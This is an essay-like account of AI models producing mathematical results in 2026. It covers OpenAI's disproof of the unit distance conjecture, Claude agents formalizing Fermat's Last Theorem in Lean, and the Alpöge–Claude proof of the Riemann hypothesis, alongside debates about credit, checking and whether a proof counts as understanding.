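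On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved this conjecture. The model's proof keeps the primes fixed and enlarges the number system instead. A grid point (a, b) is also the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. With i, 5 splits into (2 + i)(2 − i), so distances built from 5 occur in many directions. As the number system grows, a single prime can split into more factors, which give points more neighbors.

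The number of points grows too, but no faster than exponentially. Suppose that after f steps there are at most Aᶠ points, with at least Bᶠ neighbors each on average, where A and B are fixed numbers above 1. If A were 1,000 and B were 2, each of n points would have about n^0.1 neighbors, so there would be about n^1.1 pairs. Will Sawin of Princeton has shown that the actual exponent for neighbors can be 0.014. The hard part is finding number systems that can grow forever while A stays fixed, but algebraic number theorists already had them from a theorem of Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich.

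OpenAI gave a collection of Erdős problems to a general-purpose model with no special training for mathematics, and the model worked like a single solver. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) names Lijie Chen, who ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, who checked the proof, as the three people most involved. Nine outside mathematicians then wrote *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), which gives a shorter proof. They report that the model produced the mathematics in one go and that people afterward improved the writing with OpenAI's coding agent. The original proof controlled how a large number of primes split, but Sawin saw that one prime was enough.

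The model relied on the literature as much as Wiles did. Besides Golod and Shafarevich, its argument uses ideas from Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh, and from Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna. Ramakrishna is the student Wiles asked to prove a piece of theory for his work on Fermat. The model's contribution was to apply these ideas to points in the plane and to let the number system grow without limit.

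People had good reasons for not trying this. Most believed the conjecture. Sawin explains that repeating Erdős's construction in a fixed larger number system gives exactly the same bound, so nothing suggests that the choice of system matters. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using systems of limited size. He had also thought of letting the size increase, but found it intimidating, and such attempts often fail.

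Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the nine mathematicians would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same amount of time on it a month earlier, though nobody had a reason to assemble them. This is only a judgment, but she knows the relevant number theory. If she is right, people could have found the proof but had not decided to look for it.

Gowers, another of the nine, asked how many hints an expert would have needed. The first would be to look for a counterexample, which had never occurred to him when he thought about the problem. He guessed that the list would be fairly short, and much shorter than for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution to a closely related Erdős problem. For an evening he mistakenly thought the model had proved the conjecture, and he was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample. He could imagine a computer finding one by trying many things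 and getting lucky, whereas a proof seemed to require a major new idea. He would still have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation.

Two of the others raised the question of credit. Wood noted that the model's paper, which OpenAI signed alone, failed to cite closely related work. Readers assume that a human author who does this didn't know the work, but a model has in some sense seen all of it. Victor Wang wondered whether Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had expected an AI to use their papers for headline results, with money at stake.

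### Sixty agents and the zeros of the zeta function

The Riemann hypothesis states that all the zeros of the zeta function that matter for the primes lie on one vertical line. Mathematicians had not proved this, but over decades they had shown that at least 41.6% of these zeros lie on the line. In August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2%.

Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude generated and tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, copies of the model that each take on part of a job. They wrote hundreds of Python scripts, ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and reviewed one another's work. The two sessions together produced 31 million tokens (words or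 pieces of words), about as much text as a few hundred novels.

Sumner's later messages were mostly variants of "keep going" and "believe in yourself", and Anthropic thinks they helped Claude get past its doubt that it could make progress. But the second attempt involved more encouragement, more depth and perhaps more agents than the first, so there is no way to tell which made the difference. Still, the episode resembles the history of the modularity conjecture, which hardly anyone attacked because it seemed hopeless.

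Claude built on earlier human work here too. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery developed techniques for studying how the zeros are spaced, but they assumed the Riemann hypothesis. Farzad Aryan, and then Siegfred Baluyot, Daniel Goldston, Ade Irma Suriajaya and Caroline Turnage-Butterbaugh, found ways to use them without that assumption. Claude combined their results with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri.

Claude's own step used a quadratic form, in which zeros on the line contribute a positive part and zeros off the line a negative part. One can estimate the size of the positive part without knowing it in detail. For example, if a list of numbers adds up to 10 and their squares add up to 20, at least 10²/20 = 5 of them must be positive. Claude applied an inequality of this kind to the positive and negative parts together.

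Claude then had subagents look for counterexamples, prove the result again from scratch and download 54 papers to check that nobody had already found it. Claude also wrote the paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, mathematicians at Anthropic, studied the proof and wrote a shorter version for experts. Claude and another Anthropic employee, Eric Easley, wrote a formal proof in Lean. Brian Conrey and Goldston, whose work Claude had used, examined the paper for Anthropic.

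In Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, Maynard said the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that this result seemed to provide one. In August he saw no way to prove the Riemann hypothesis with these methods. Sutherland thought the work showed that AI could do research, not only solve problems that people give it. Claude had changed the question itself when it could not prove the hypothesis, and improved a bound instead.

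### Fermat's Last Theorem in 29,511 pieces

The best public record of AI agents working as a community is Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, which describes how a team of Claude agents wrote a complete formal proof of the theorem in eleven days in August 2026. The proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean. It follows the argument of Wiles and Taylor, so the agents already had the main ideas and only had to find the many steps that papers for human readers leave out.

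The first attempts failed. Anthropic reports that the agents made some early progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They also duplicated one another's work, according to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), a project page at Columbia University. The effort succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform on which agents share one large graph of theorem statements.

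*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where agents can split up a proof. An agent that wants to prove a hard theorem may assume simpler statements that nobody has proved yet, as long as Lean confirms that the theorem follows from them. The simpler statements then become problems that other agents can solve without reading anything else. The paper's example is the sensitivity conjecture, a theorem about high-dimensional cubes whose proof needs three main lemmas. Once agents have proved every lemma, the platform marks the theorem as proved. Nobody can edit a statement after posting it, so later proofs can rely on it. Agents also describe each theorem in ordinary language so that others can find and reuse it.

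People wrote only the one-line statement of the final theorem and occasionally suggested priorities, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". Dozens of agents did the rest. They had proved about 2,100 theorems by the end of the second day, including the 3–5 switch, and more than 10,000 by the sixth. At 10 p.m. on August 17 they proved the last open statement, which within seconds completed the proofs of Ribet's theorem, Fermat's Last Theorem and the main step from Wiles's proof.

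The agents made several kinds of mistake:

- They misjudged how hard things were. One agent rated a lemma at a few days, and another noticed that it needed Ribet's theorem, which the project had put at months. In the other direction, a step that the agents expected to take weeks took two hours and sixteen minutes.
- They posted false statements. Other agents usually checked a statement before anyone tried to prove it, and this caught several errors early. On the last day a false lemma passed one reviewer, and a second reviewer caught it by calculating a case that the first had only argued through.
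- They approved faulty reasoning. About an hour and a half before the end, an agent rechecked a lemma after another agent objected, and found that it had cancelled a multiplication when it shouldn't have. If 2x = 2y, then x = y for ordinary numbers, but not on a clock, where twice 3 and twice 9 both come to 6. Elliptic curves behave like the clock in this respect.
- They repeated themselves. About two in five of the theorem statements inside the proof files repeat, word for word, a statement in another file, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files.

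A false lemma could waste time but not make the final theorem false, because Lean checks every step down to the axioms. The platform checks each piece separately, so Anthropic rebuilt the whole proof as one project and also ran it through an independent checker. People only have to trust the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, which software confirmed matches the one in Mathlib.

The duplication is a more lasting problem. Claude wrote in its own assessment that the proof is not readable as mathematics and that its versions of the theorems of Ribet and Mazur are too narrow for general use. Updating Lean and Mathlib by a few versions required individual repairs to 5,672 of the 29,511 proof files. The agents shared a goal and a plan, but nobody had asked them to produce a well-organized library. Buzzard leads a human project to formalize the theorem, funded until 2029, which reviews every contribution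 and moves the general parts into Mathlib. Nevertheless, he judged from Claude's proof that AI formalizations are now robust enough to build on.

### OpenAI's release of October 6

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Daniel Litt, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote about the unit distance result, had already noticed that AI did its best independent work by going through whole lists of problems, while a person picks a few and tries to understand them deeply.

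Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results each came from one prompt to one agent. The average result took about three hours of the kind of computing that ChatGPT subscribers can buy. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this costs $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the total was between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per result.

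One paper proves that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Previously, nobody could rule out zeros in any strip of fixed width. The number theorist Frank Calegari called the theorem a very strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. The paper did not come from the standard procedure and probably took far more computing. The catalog *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) also lists a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which determines how well fast algorithms can approximate the answers to many hard problems. Another paper proves that five colors are not enough to color the plane so that any two points at distance 1 have different colors.

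Even agents that worked alone drew on one another's results. At least four other papers in the release cite the one about the 7/8 bound. A paper that settles whether an algorithm can always decide if a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions depends on two more papers from the release. The papers build on one another as those in a research literature do, although they all appeared on the same day.

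Lean checked the main results of 300 of the 719 manuscripts, or about 42%, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarizes The Verge's reporting. The first outside readers of the rest were the specialists who downloaded them. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three papers over a sign error and repaired 14 others. Those 17 papers were 2.4% of the 722 released, and they were found in only four days, so the full number with errors is probably higher. People also had to compare the formal statements with the original problems. This is easy for the 7/8 bound, because its statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. Someone outside OpenAI has also rerun the Lean check for that result.

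Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, and most of the others prove general statements. In May, Gowers wondered whether AI might have an advantage only in certain kinds of problem, such as finding unlikely counterexamples. He bet against that idea, and the October results support his bet.

### How agents differ from human groups

Human groups keep much of their knowledge in people's heads, so a field can lose it when experts leave, as happened with foliations. A single agent has a poor memory for a long project because it can keep only a limited amount of text in view, but every other agent can immediately read anything it writes on a shared graph. One agent finished a step that was expected to take weeks, and most of the hard part was already in a proof it had written two days earlier.

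Copies of one model have the same knowledge, so unlike people, they gain little from dividing a problem by expertise. The unit distance proof required knowledge of both an old question in geometry and some fairly advanced number theory. People would probably have needed a team, but a single agent was enough. Agents still divide the work, and in the Fermat project some mainly wrote proofs while others reviewed statements.

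Copies of a model may also share blind spots. If a reviewer misses one false statement in ten, two reviewers with unrelated weaknesses miss one in a hundred, but two with identical weaknesses still miss one in ten. The Fermat agents caught many of one another's errors, so their weaknesses can't have been identical. But Claude chose most of the published excerpts, so we can't tell from them how many errors got past every reviewer. Lean checks proofs independently of the model.

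Adding more agents doesn't always help. Chen and colleagues compare two projects that formalized textbooks. One used 30,000 agents and an estimated $100,000 of computing to write 130,000 lines of Lean. The other used six agents on Prove2Me and $400 of subscriptions to write 151,000 lines. The smaller project had newer models and lower prices, and the books differed, so the comparison can't show how much the shared graph contributed. They suggest running the same model with and without the shared graph, which would also be a good test of the communal account.

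Agents don't need sleep, and several of the Fermat excerpts are from between two and four in the morning. The agents' persistence probably matters more. Few mathematicians would start again after 650 failed ideas, and no department would assign its staff 4,000 open problems. Tsimerman thought AI systems can explore intimidating constructions for longer without getting overwhelmed.

Agents also have little reason to protect their reputations. Wiles kept quiet about the gap in his proof for months, while a Claude agent that had wrongly approved a lemma wrote that it "must post a correction promptly". But the companies compete for credit. OpenAI released the prompts for only ten of its 372 results. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Francesco Fournier-Facio complained that OpenAI's initial announcement of an earlier result,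 on the soficity problem in group theory, left out two recent papers that had advanced the problem. He thought the company's mathematicians had done their best to credit that work in OpenAI's paper. OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper.

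## The Riemann hypothesis, November 2026

On 20 November 2026, two works on the Riemann hypothesis went online within hours of each other. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he and Claude had found in about six weeks. Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, then posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who said he had spent twelve years on it and used no AI. Alpöge's proof is correct. Masullo's draft has gaps and mistakes, and nobody yet knows whether he can repair them.

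### What the hypothesis says

Primes become rarer among larger numbers. Near a large number n, about one number in log n is prime, and adding up these chances gives an estimate of how many primes there are up to any point. The Riemann hypothesis limits how far the true count can differ from the estimate.

| Up to | Primes | Estimate | Gap | Largest gap the hypothesis allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
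| 1 million | 78,498 | 78,628 | 130 | 550 |
| 100 million | 5,761,455 | 5,762,209 | 754 | 7,329 |
| 10 billion | 455,052,511 | 455,055,615 | 3,104 | 91,617 |

Bernhard Riemann found in 1859 that the error in estimating the number of primes up to x depends on the zeros of the zeta function. Each zero adds a wave to the count of primes, and if the real part of the zero is β, the wave grows roughly like x^β. The zeros that matter are symmetric about the line with real part ½, so any zero to the left of the line has a partner to the right, whose wave grows faster than √x. Riemann's hypothesis is that all these zeros are on the line, which would keep the waves as small as possible, growing only like √x.

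OpenAI's October theorem, which ruled out zeros with real parts above 7/8, fell far short of the Riemann hypothesis. There are about 38 billion primes up to a trillion. Ignoring some smaller factors, the October theorem still allowed the standard estimate of that count to be off by about 32 billion, while the Riemann hypothesis allows an error of about a million.

Alpöge's proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes a similar claim about primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19, … Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had proved hundreds of theorems that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", and the conclusions of all these theorems now hold.

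### Alpöge and Claude

Alpöge was a junior fellow at Harvard before he joined Anthropic, according to Maier (2026) in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Like Wiles, he had wanted to solve his problem since he was young. In the four-page note announcing the proof, he wrote that as a student he had secretly planned to attempt the problem decades later and had tried to learn every tool that might help.

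He started from a theorem about a simpler problem. Around 1940 André Weil proved a version of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over remainders modulo a prime p, like the ones Wiles studied. For an elliptic curve, it says that the number of solutions differs from p by at most 2√p. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found an elementary proof for some of these curves, using a polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution. If such a polynomial has degree 1,000 and is zero 50 times over at each solution, there can be at most 20 solutions. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to being zero 50 times over, a difficulty Alpöge compared to differentiating a whole number.

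He saw a form of Stepanov's argument, without the repeated zeros, in one of the proofs that OpenAI released on 6 October. His timeline, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, also describes, starts there:

- 6 October: the argument from OpenAI's release.
- 9 October: a fact about divisibility by high powers of certain primes.
- From 19 October: a short new proof of Weil's theorem and of Pierre Deligne's generalization of it.
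- 20 October: the switch to the sum over primes that the final proof uses.
- 16 November: the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

Alpöge divides the credit fairly clearly. He writes that he set himself and Claude to work on combining two ideas from the simpler setting, and that he found the right place to try the combination with ordinary primes. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him. His main example is a chain of constructions that serves the same purpose as Stepanov's repeated zeros. Claude proposed that for a sum over primes up to x, the chain should have about √x links. Alpöge admits that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics in the later stages.

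He also thanked seventeen people by name, "among many others", without saying what each had done. They include Peter Sarnak, who had urged Wiles to find somebody to talk to, and Jarred Sumner, who had encouraged Claude in the work that led to the August bound on the zeros. He praised the people at OpenAI for their choice of results.

Alpöge, who gave this account, works for the company that sells Claude, and Claude compiled the timeline. He warned that where Claude was the expert, he was paraphrasing its summary, which might make no sense. But his account is unusually generous to his collaborator, and the working sessions probably left a written record, so historians may be able to check it more closely than they can check Newton's memories of 1666.

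### How the argument works

The proof extends an old method of studying primes, which compares the size of a number with its divisors. For example, there are 184,756 ways to choose 10 things from 20, and this number equals 4 × 11 × 13 × 17 × 19. It must be divisible by every prime between 10 and 20, and it is smaller than 4¹⁰, which is about a million, so the product of those primes is also less than 4¹⁰. The same argument shows that the product of the primes between n and 2n is less than 4ⁿ. Pafnuty Chebyshev used this kind of comparison in the nineteenth century.

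Alpöge and Claude compare size and divisibility for a large family of functions instead of one number:

1. They start with functions that have a great deal of symmetry, like the modular forms in Wiles's proof, and apply a theta lift, a standard way of turning a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. They repeat this about √x times. Each lift makes the functions divisible by more powers of certain primes.
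2. They measure the size of the whole family with a single number, a determinant, and show that it can't be too large.
3. They show that it can't be too small either. This is a many-dimensional version of the fact that a whole number other than 0 is at least 1 away from 0.
4. The largest terms in the two bounds are equal, so they cancel. What remains is an inequality saying that a weighted sum over primes can't exceed its expected value by much more than √x.
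5. A zero to the right of the line would make this sum swing far above its expected value as well as far below it. The upper limit is therefore enough to rule out such zeros, by a theorem of Edmund Landau. The mirror symmetry then rules out zeros to the left.

Each lift in the chain adds a fixed amount of divisibility, but the errors grow with the square of the number of lifts. The two balance at about √x lifts, so the final bound is about √x. The proof controls the errors with Selmer groups and Euler systems, tools that Wiles struggled with.

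Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), places nearly all the difficulty in reaching the inequality, after which the analysis is fairly standard. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, according to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026). Claude and Alpöge drew on far more earlier work than Newton took from Wallis.

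### Checked in a day, shortened in five

Alpöge released 175,187 Lean files and no paper. He had produced an explanation in ordinary language, but he considered it unreadable and said it ran to more than 250,000 pages. He reported that its first theorem began by explaining that a number other than ½ is either greater or less than ½. The following Monday he admitted that the page count was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as about 60,000 pages and quotes Alpöge as saying "I bet most is unnecessary in the end". *« C’était une blague »* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that he also apologized and conceded that his code was full of garbage.

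None of this affected whether the proof was right. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who had worked on the prime-gap project, compiled all the files on the day of the release. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that they compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC and that Lean's kernel had rechecked every one by about 18:17. Two kernels written independently by other people also accepted the proof that evening. Sutherland used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run the kernels, but the kernels themselves checked the proof.

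The next day, the organization that develops Lean and the Mathlib Initiative said jointly that they had full confidence in the proof. About a week earlier, Buzzard had published a list of four things to check in any such proof, and Torres reports that this one passed them all. The Lean code has to compile, its main theorem has to be the real Riemann hypothesis, the code has to prove that theorem, and it must not depend on a kernel bug. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo also finished his own checks on the day of the joint statement, and describes them in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

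On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines. The original had about 17 million, more than 200 times as many. They also released an edition of about 300,000 lines meant for reading, so the shortest version of a formal proof isn't the easiest to follow. Rubinstein had checked the compact edition by the next day.

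Perelman's readers had to expand his 70 pages about fifteenfold. This proof needed the opposite treatment at first, because Claude had written out far too much. But cutting lines is only a small part of digestion, and several people have started on the rest:

- Rubinstein used three companies' AI models to write a guide for the ordinary zeta function. His version of 22 November has 265 pages and works out the simplest case in full. It still takes the central inequality from thirteen statements that it doesn't prove.
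- A Google employee used Gemini to write a 43-page account. No mathematician had yet read it when Lausson (2026), in *De 17 millions de lignes de code à 43 pages*, reported on it on 30 November.
- Jack Thorne, a number theorist at Cambridge, gave a talk on the proof on 1 December. Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the lecture theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

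Others were using the method before anyone had written a complete explanation of it. On 29 November, *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (Axiom Math, 2026) extended it to larger number systems. One example is the numbers a + b√2, where a and b are fractions. Here 7 is no longer prime, because it equals (3 + √2)(3 − √2), so the system has its own primes and its own zeta function. Alpöge had expected a result of this kind. The new proof relies on three theorems from the literature, and Lean has checked the steps from them to the conclusion.

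### Masullo's draft

Masullo earned his doctorate in 2019 under Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford. EconoTimes' *Stanford Professor Releases Draft Claiming General Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (2026) reports that he said the work took twelve years, so he started it as a student. Conrad had been reading the manuscript for months and had sent back extensive comments. The plan was to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the manuscript, show it to enough people and then announce it.

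Alpöge's release ended that plan. Vakil posted the draft in *Hurried Announcement* (2026) at 18:18 UTC, just as Sutherland's kernel check was finishing and shortly before he had to chair a meeting that would last for hours. He wrote that the work was "all human, with no AI" and looked good so far, and that he hoped people would check it quickly and fill any small gaps.

Eight hours later he added that he had already received several reports of errors, according to Il Post's *C'è un altro matematico che potrebbe aver dimostrato l'ipotesi di Riemann* (2026). Some readers had used AI models to look for them. Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Conrad's description of the manuscript as "undergoing major revision". He said that experts couldn't judge the method until the revision was finished. By 2 December a group of volunteers had listed gaps and false intermediate theorems in the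 draft.

False intermediate theorems are a serious problem, but they don't show that the approach is hopeless. Wiles's first manuscript also had a step that failed, and he found a way around it. In his blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), Frank Calegari was more doubtful because he had heard rumors around 2017 that Masullo claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and several other great conjectures. He added that he had never met Masullo and that readers should take this with a massive grain of salt. He also put little weight on AI reports of errors, because the models often describe easily fixable mistakes as serious.

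### Who did what

| Stage | Alpöge and Claude | Masullo |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Riemann, 1859, and later mathematicians for the general form | The same |
| Inherited tools | Stepanov's method, OpenAI's October argument, decades of number theory | Existing number theory, and training under Conrad |
| Key ideas | Alpöge chose the direction, and Claude supplied much of the later argument | Masullo, as far as anyone has said |
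| Written proof | Alpöge and Claude, in Lean only | Masullo, in a 940-page draft |
| Checking | Sutherland, Rubinstein, the Lean and Mathlib organizations and others, within a day | Conrad for months, then volunteers, who found errors |
| Digestion | Sernau's group, Rubinstein, Naskręcki, Thorne and others, still under way | Conrad's comments, and a planned year of polishing |
| Reuse | Axiom Math, after nine days | None yet |

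Alpöge's proof is not a solitary breakthrough in the sense used here, whether one calls Claude a collaborator or a tool, since by his own account some of the decisive ideas came from Claude. Alpöge's own contribution is harder to judge. In August, Claude worked with Sumner, who isn't a mathematician, and only improved a bound. In the fall it worked with Alpöge, an expert who had prepared for the problem since his student days, and succeeded. His expertise seems to have mattered, but by then OpenAI had published its argument, and Claude may have been a stronger model. Calegari couldn't tell how much of Alpöge's record was due to skill rather than better models and more computing, but assumed it was some of both.

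Masullo comes closer to the traditional picture of the lone genius. If his method works, it will be a strong example for the individualist view, because he will have spent twelve years on a route that nobody else is known to have taken. But Il Post reports that he and Conrad have worked together for more than ten years, and nobody has published an account of what Conrad contributed.

This was much faster. Alpöge's timeline covers 41 days, not including the years Alpöge spent learning the subject or the work behind OpenAI's argument. The speed also surprised people who follow AI closely. Mowshowitz reports that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s as of July, and around 2035 just before the announcement.

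The two cases differ even more in checking than in speed. Every step of Alpöge's proof had passed Lean before he released it, so checkers could confirm it without understanding it. Masullo's readers have to understand each step well enough to tell whether a mistake is minor or fatal. After one expert had spent months reading the proof, a crowd reported remaining errors within hours, though Conrad may have known about some of them. Katz also missed the gap in Wiles's proof at first.

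### The pressure to publish

Both releases came earlier than they should have. Alpöge wrote that he would have liked to finish much sooner, that he had discussed the timing with Anthropic's leadership, and that he felt he "just could not live" if he waited any longer. With a few more days, he might have had a much shorter proof, and he would not have had to apologize for the page count. The damage was small, because his proof was complete and others quickly improved it.

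Masullo had more to lose. Conrad said that Vakil and Masullo faced "two unpalatable options": revealing an unfinished paper or watching an AI company take the credit. They revealed it, and strangers picked through a draft that its author had expected to spend another year improving, while newspapers presented it as the human side of a contest with machines. Calegari thought Vakil's post was a mistake for this reason, and because it seemed to carry the endorsement of the American Mathematical Society's president.

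The hurry may not have gained Masullo anything. Alpöge's proof was already public and about to pass its checks, so an unfinished draft couldn't win priority for the theorem. A correct proof by a different route would still be a major achievement a year later, as Calegari also wrote. If Masullo only wanted to show that his ideas came first, Vakil could have posted a cryptographic fingerprint of the manuscript while Masullo and Conrad kept revising it in private.

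## Does a proof count as progress before people understand it?

In the week after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed its checks, Kevin Buzzard told The Register that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*). Buzzard, who has spent years promoting Lean, wasn't disputing the result. He meant that a proof can establish a theorem without showing anyone why it is true. Hardy could have counted such a theorem as progress, but Thurston would have seen little value in it until people learned something from it.

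### Mochizuki and the abc conjecture

Mathematicians had already spent fourteen years with a famous proof that hardly any of them could follow. It concerns the abc conjecture, which is about sums a + b = c where the three whole numbers have no common factor. The number r is the product of the distinct primes that divide a, b or c. For 4 + 9 = 13, the primes are 2, 3 and 13, so r is 78.

Usually r is much larger than c. Exceptions need numbers with heavily repeated primes, as in

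2 + 6,436,341 = 6,436,343

where 6,436,341 is 3¹⁰ × 109 and 6,436,343 is 23⁵. Here r is only 2 × 3 × 23 × 109 = 15,042. The conjecture limits how often this can happen. For any power above 1, even 1.01, only finitely many sums have c larger than r raised to that power.

Number theorists wanted this because so much follows from it. Suppose aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Raising a number to a power adds no new primes, so r is at most a × b × c, which is less than c³. By the conjecture, cⁿ is at most some fixed multiple of r^1.01, so it is less than the same multiple of c^3.03. This is impossible once n is large enough, so Fermat's Last Theorem for all large n follows in only a few lines.

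In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University put four papers on his website, about 500 pages in total, and said they proved the abc conjecture. They used inter-universal Teichmüller theory, which he had spent years developing, largely by himself and in terms he had mostly invented. In 2018 the German mathematicians Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix announced that a crucial step didn't follow. Mochizuki's theory keeps apart many copies of what look like the same object. Scholze and Stix treated the copies as identical and found nothing left that could produce the inequality he needed. He replied that their simplification removed the point of the theory. In *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (2025), he was still arguing about when such copies count as the same.

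The journal of Mochizuki's own institute published his papers in 2021, but this changed few minds. According to the blog post *ABC is Still a Conjecture*, most mathematicians lost interest after 2018, and the remaining defenders are a small circle in Kyoto and Nottingham. Joshi (2025) takes a third position in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*. He finds that Mochizuki's papers don't supply the many distinct copies the argument needs, but says he can construct them another way.

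Mochizuki and several colleagues have started to translate the theory into Lean. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) includes skeleton code for the disputed step and presents Lean as a tool for communication as well as verification.

Others may settle the conjecture first. On 7 December 2026, Levent Alpöge announced that he and an unnamed colleague had proved it and a long list of other results in number theory, relying very heavily on Claude. *Levent Alpöge* (Hunt, 2026) describes the release as 41 Lean files that contain only statements, with the word "sorry", which Lean accepts as a placeholder, where each proof should be. The mathematician Daniel Litt expected the proofs to follow shortly, according to Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026), but as of 8 December outsiders had no proofs to check. The technology writer Aakash Gupta compared the release to Robert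 Hooke's publication of his law of springs as a scrambled anagram in 1676. That same year, Newton also used an anagram to hide the basis of his calculus from Leibniz.

A Lean proof of the abc conjecture would not show that Mochizuki's argument works, because the conjecture could be true even if his proof is wrong. But it would remove the main reason for wanting to know whether his argument works.

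Mochizuki's proof and the Riemann proof have both baffled experts, but the difficulty casts doubt only on Mochizuki's. Readers have to learn his theory before they can judge a single step, so everyone else has to take someone's word for it, and when very able people can't see why a step follows, that is a reason to doubt the step. Anyone who doubts the Riemann proof can run the checker again, as Andrew Sutherland did on the first day, so experts' failure to understand it shows only that it is hard to read.

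### What a proof is for

Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede, who work on the philosophy of mathematics, think this still leaves out something essential. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (December 2026), they argued that mathematicians value proofs because a proof gives them a reason to believe a theorem without trusting anybody. In principle, a reader can check it alone, but this requires that people can grasp the proof and pass it on.

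Ordinary proofs have gaps and small mistakes. The usual explanation for their reliability is that someone could, with enough work, turn them into formal proofs, which makes the formal proof the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede expect the large number of AI formalizations to make mathematicians rethink what they want from a proof, and they want the new ideal to include insight.

Their point about trust is weaker than their point about insight. Somebody who runs Lean's kernel on the Riemann proof doesn't have to trust Alpöge or Claude, only a small program that many people have inspected. A person checking the proof unaided, at one line a minute for 40 hours a week, would need about 136 years for the original 17 million lines. The version of about 76,000 lines that Anthropic's staff and Claude produced five days later would take about 32 weeks, not counting the library it relies on. But a reader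 could check every line and still not understand why the theorem is true.

In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) argue that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to do what mathematicians need it to do. A correct proof may establish something that interests nobody, or may not help anyone understand why an interesting theorem holds. They cite the philosopher Yehuda Rav, who imagined an oracle that could tell whether any mathematical statement is true. Rav thought it would be a disaster for mathematics, because people invent most of their methods and concepts while looking for proofs.

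Weatherall and Wolfson use productive mistakes as evidence that correctness isn't necessary. Henri Poincaré first claimed that any three-dimensional space with the same homology as the 3-sphere (roughly, the same number of holes) must be the 3-sphere. He then found a counterexample, which one can build by gluing together opposite faces of a dodecahedron, and this led him to the conjecture that Perelman proved. His false claim started a century of work by Smale, Freedman, Thurston and Perelman, but it did so because he found out that it was false. Weatherall and Wolfson also accept that mathematicians need correct arguments in the end.

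They also concede that just knowing whether a theorem is true can be valuable when other proofs depend on it. In February 2026, they wrote that mathematicians almost never resolve a disagreement by formalizing the disputed argument. Two months later, Mochizuki reported that he was trying to do this.

A reviewer suggested to Weatherall and Wolfson that a well-written AI proof of a hard result would be worth far more than a proof by a lone genius who never tells anyone. They agreed, because mathematics is a group activity, but added that the AI proof would have value only through the thinking it prompts in human mathematicians. Human work can also fail to prompt that thinking. Newton's tract of October 1666 did nothing for mathematics while it sat among his papers, and Mochizuki shared everything but still reached few people. The Riemann proof did better. Within two weeks, several people were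 writing guides to it and hundreds had gone to hear Jack Thorne explain it.

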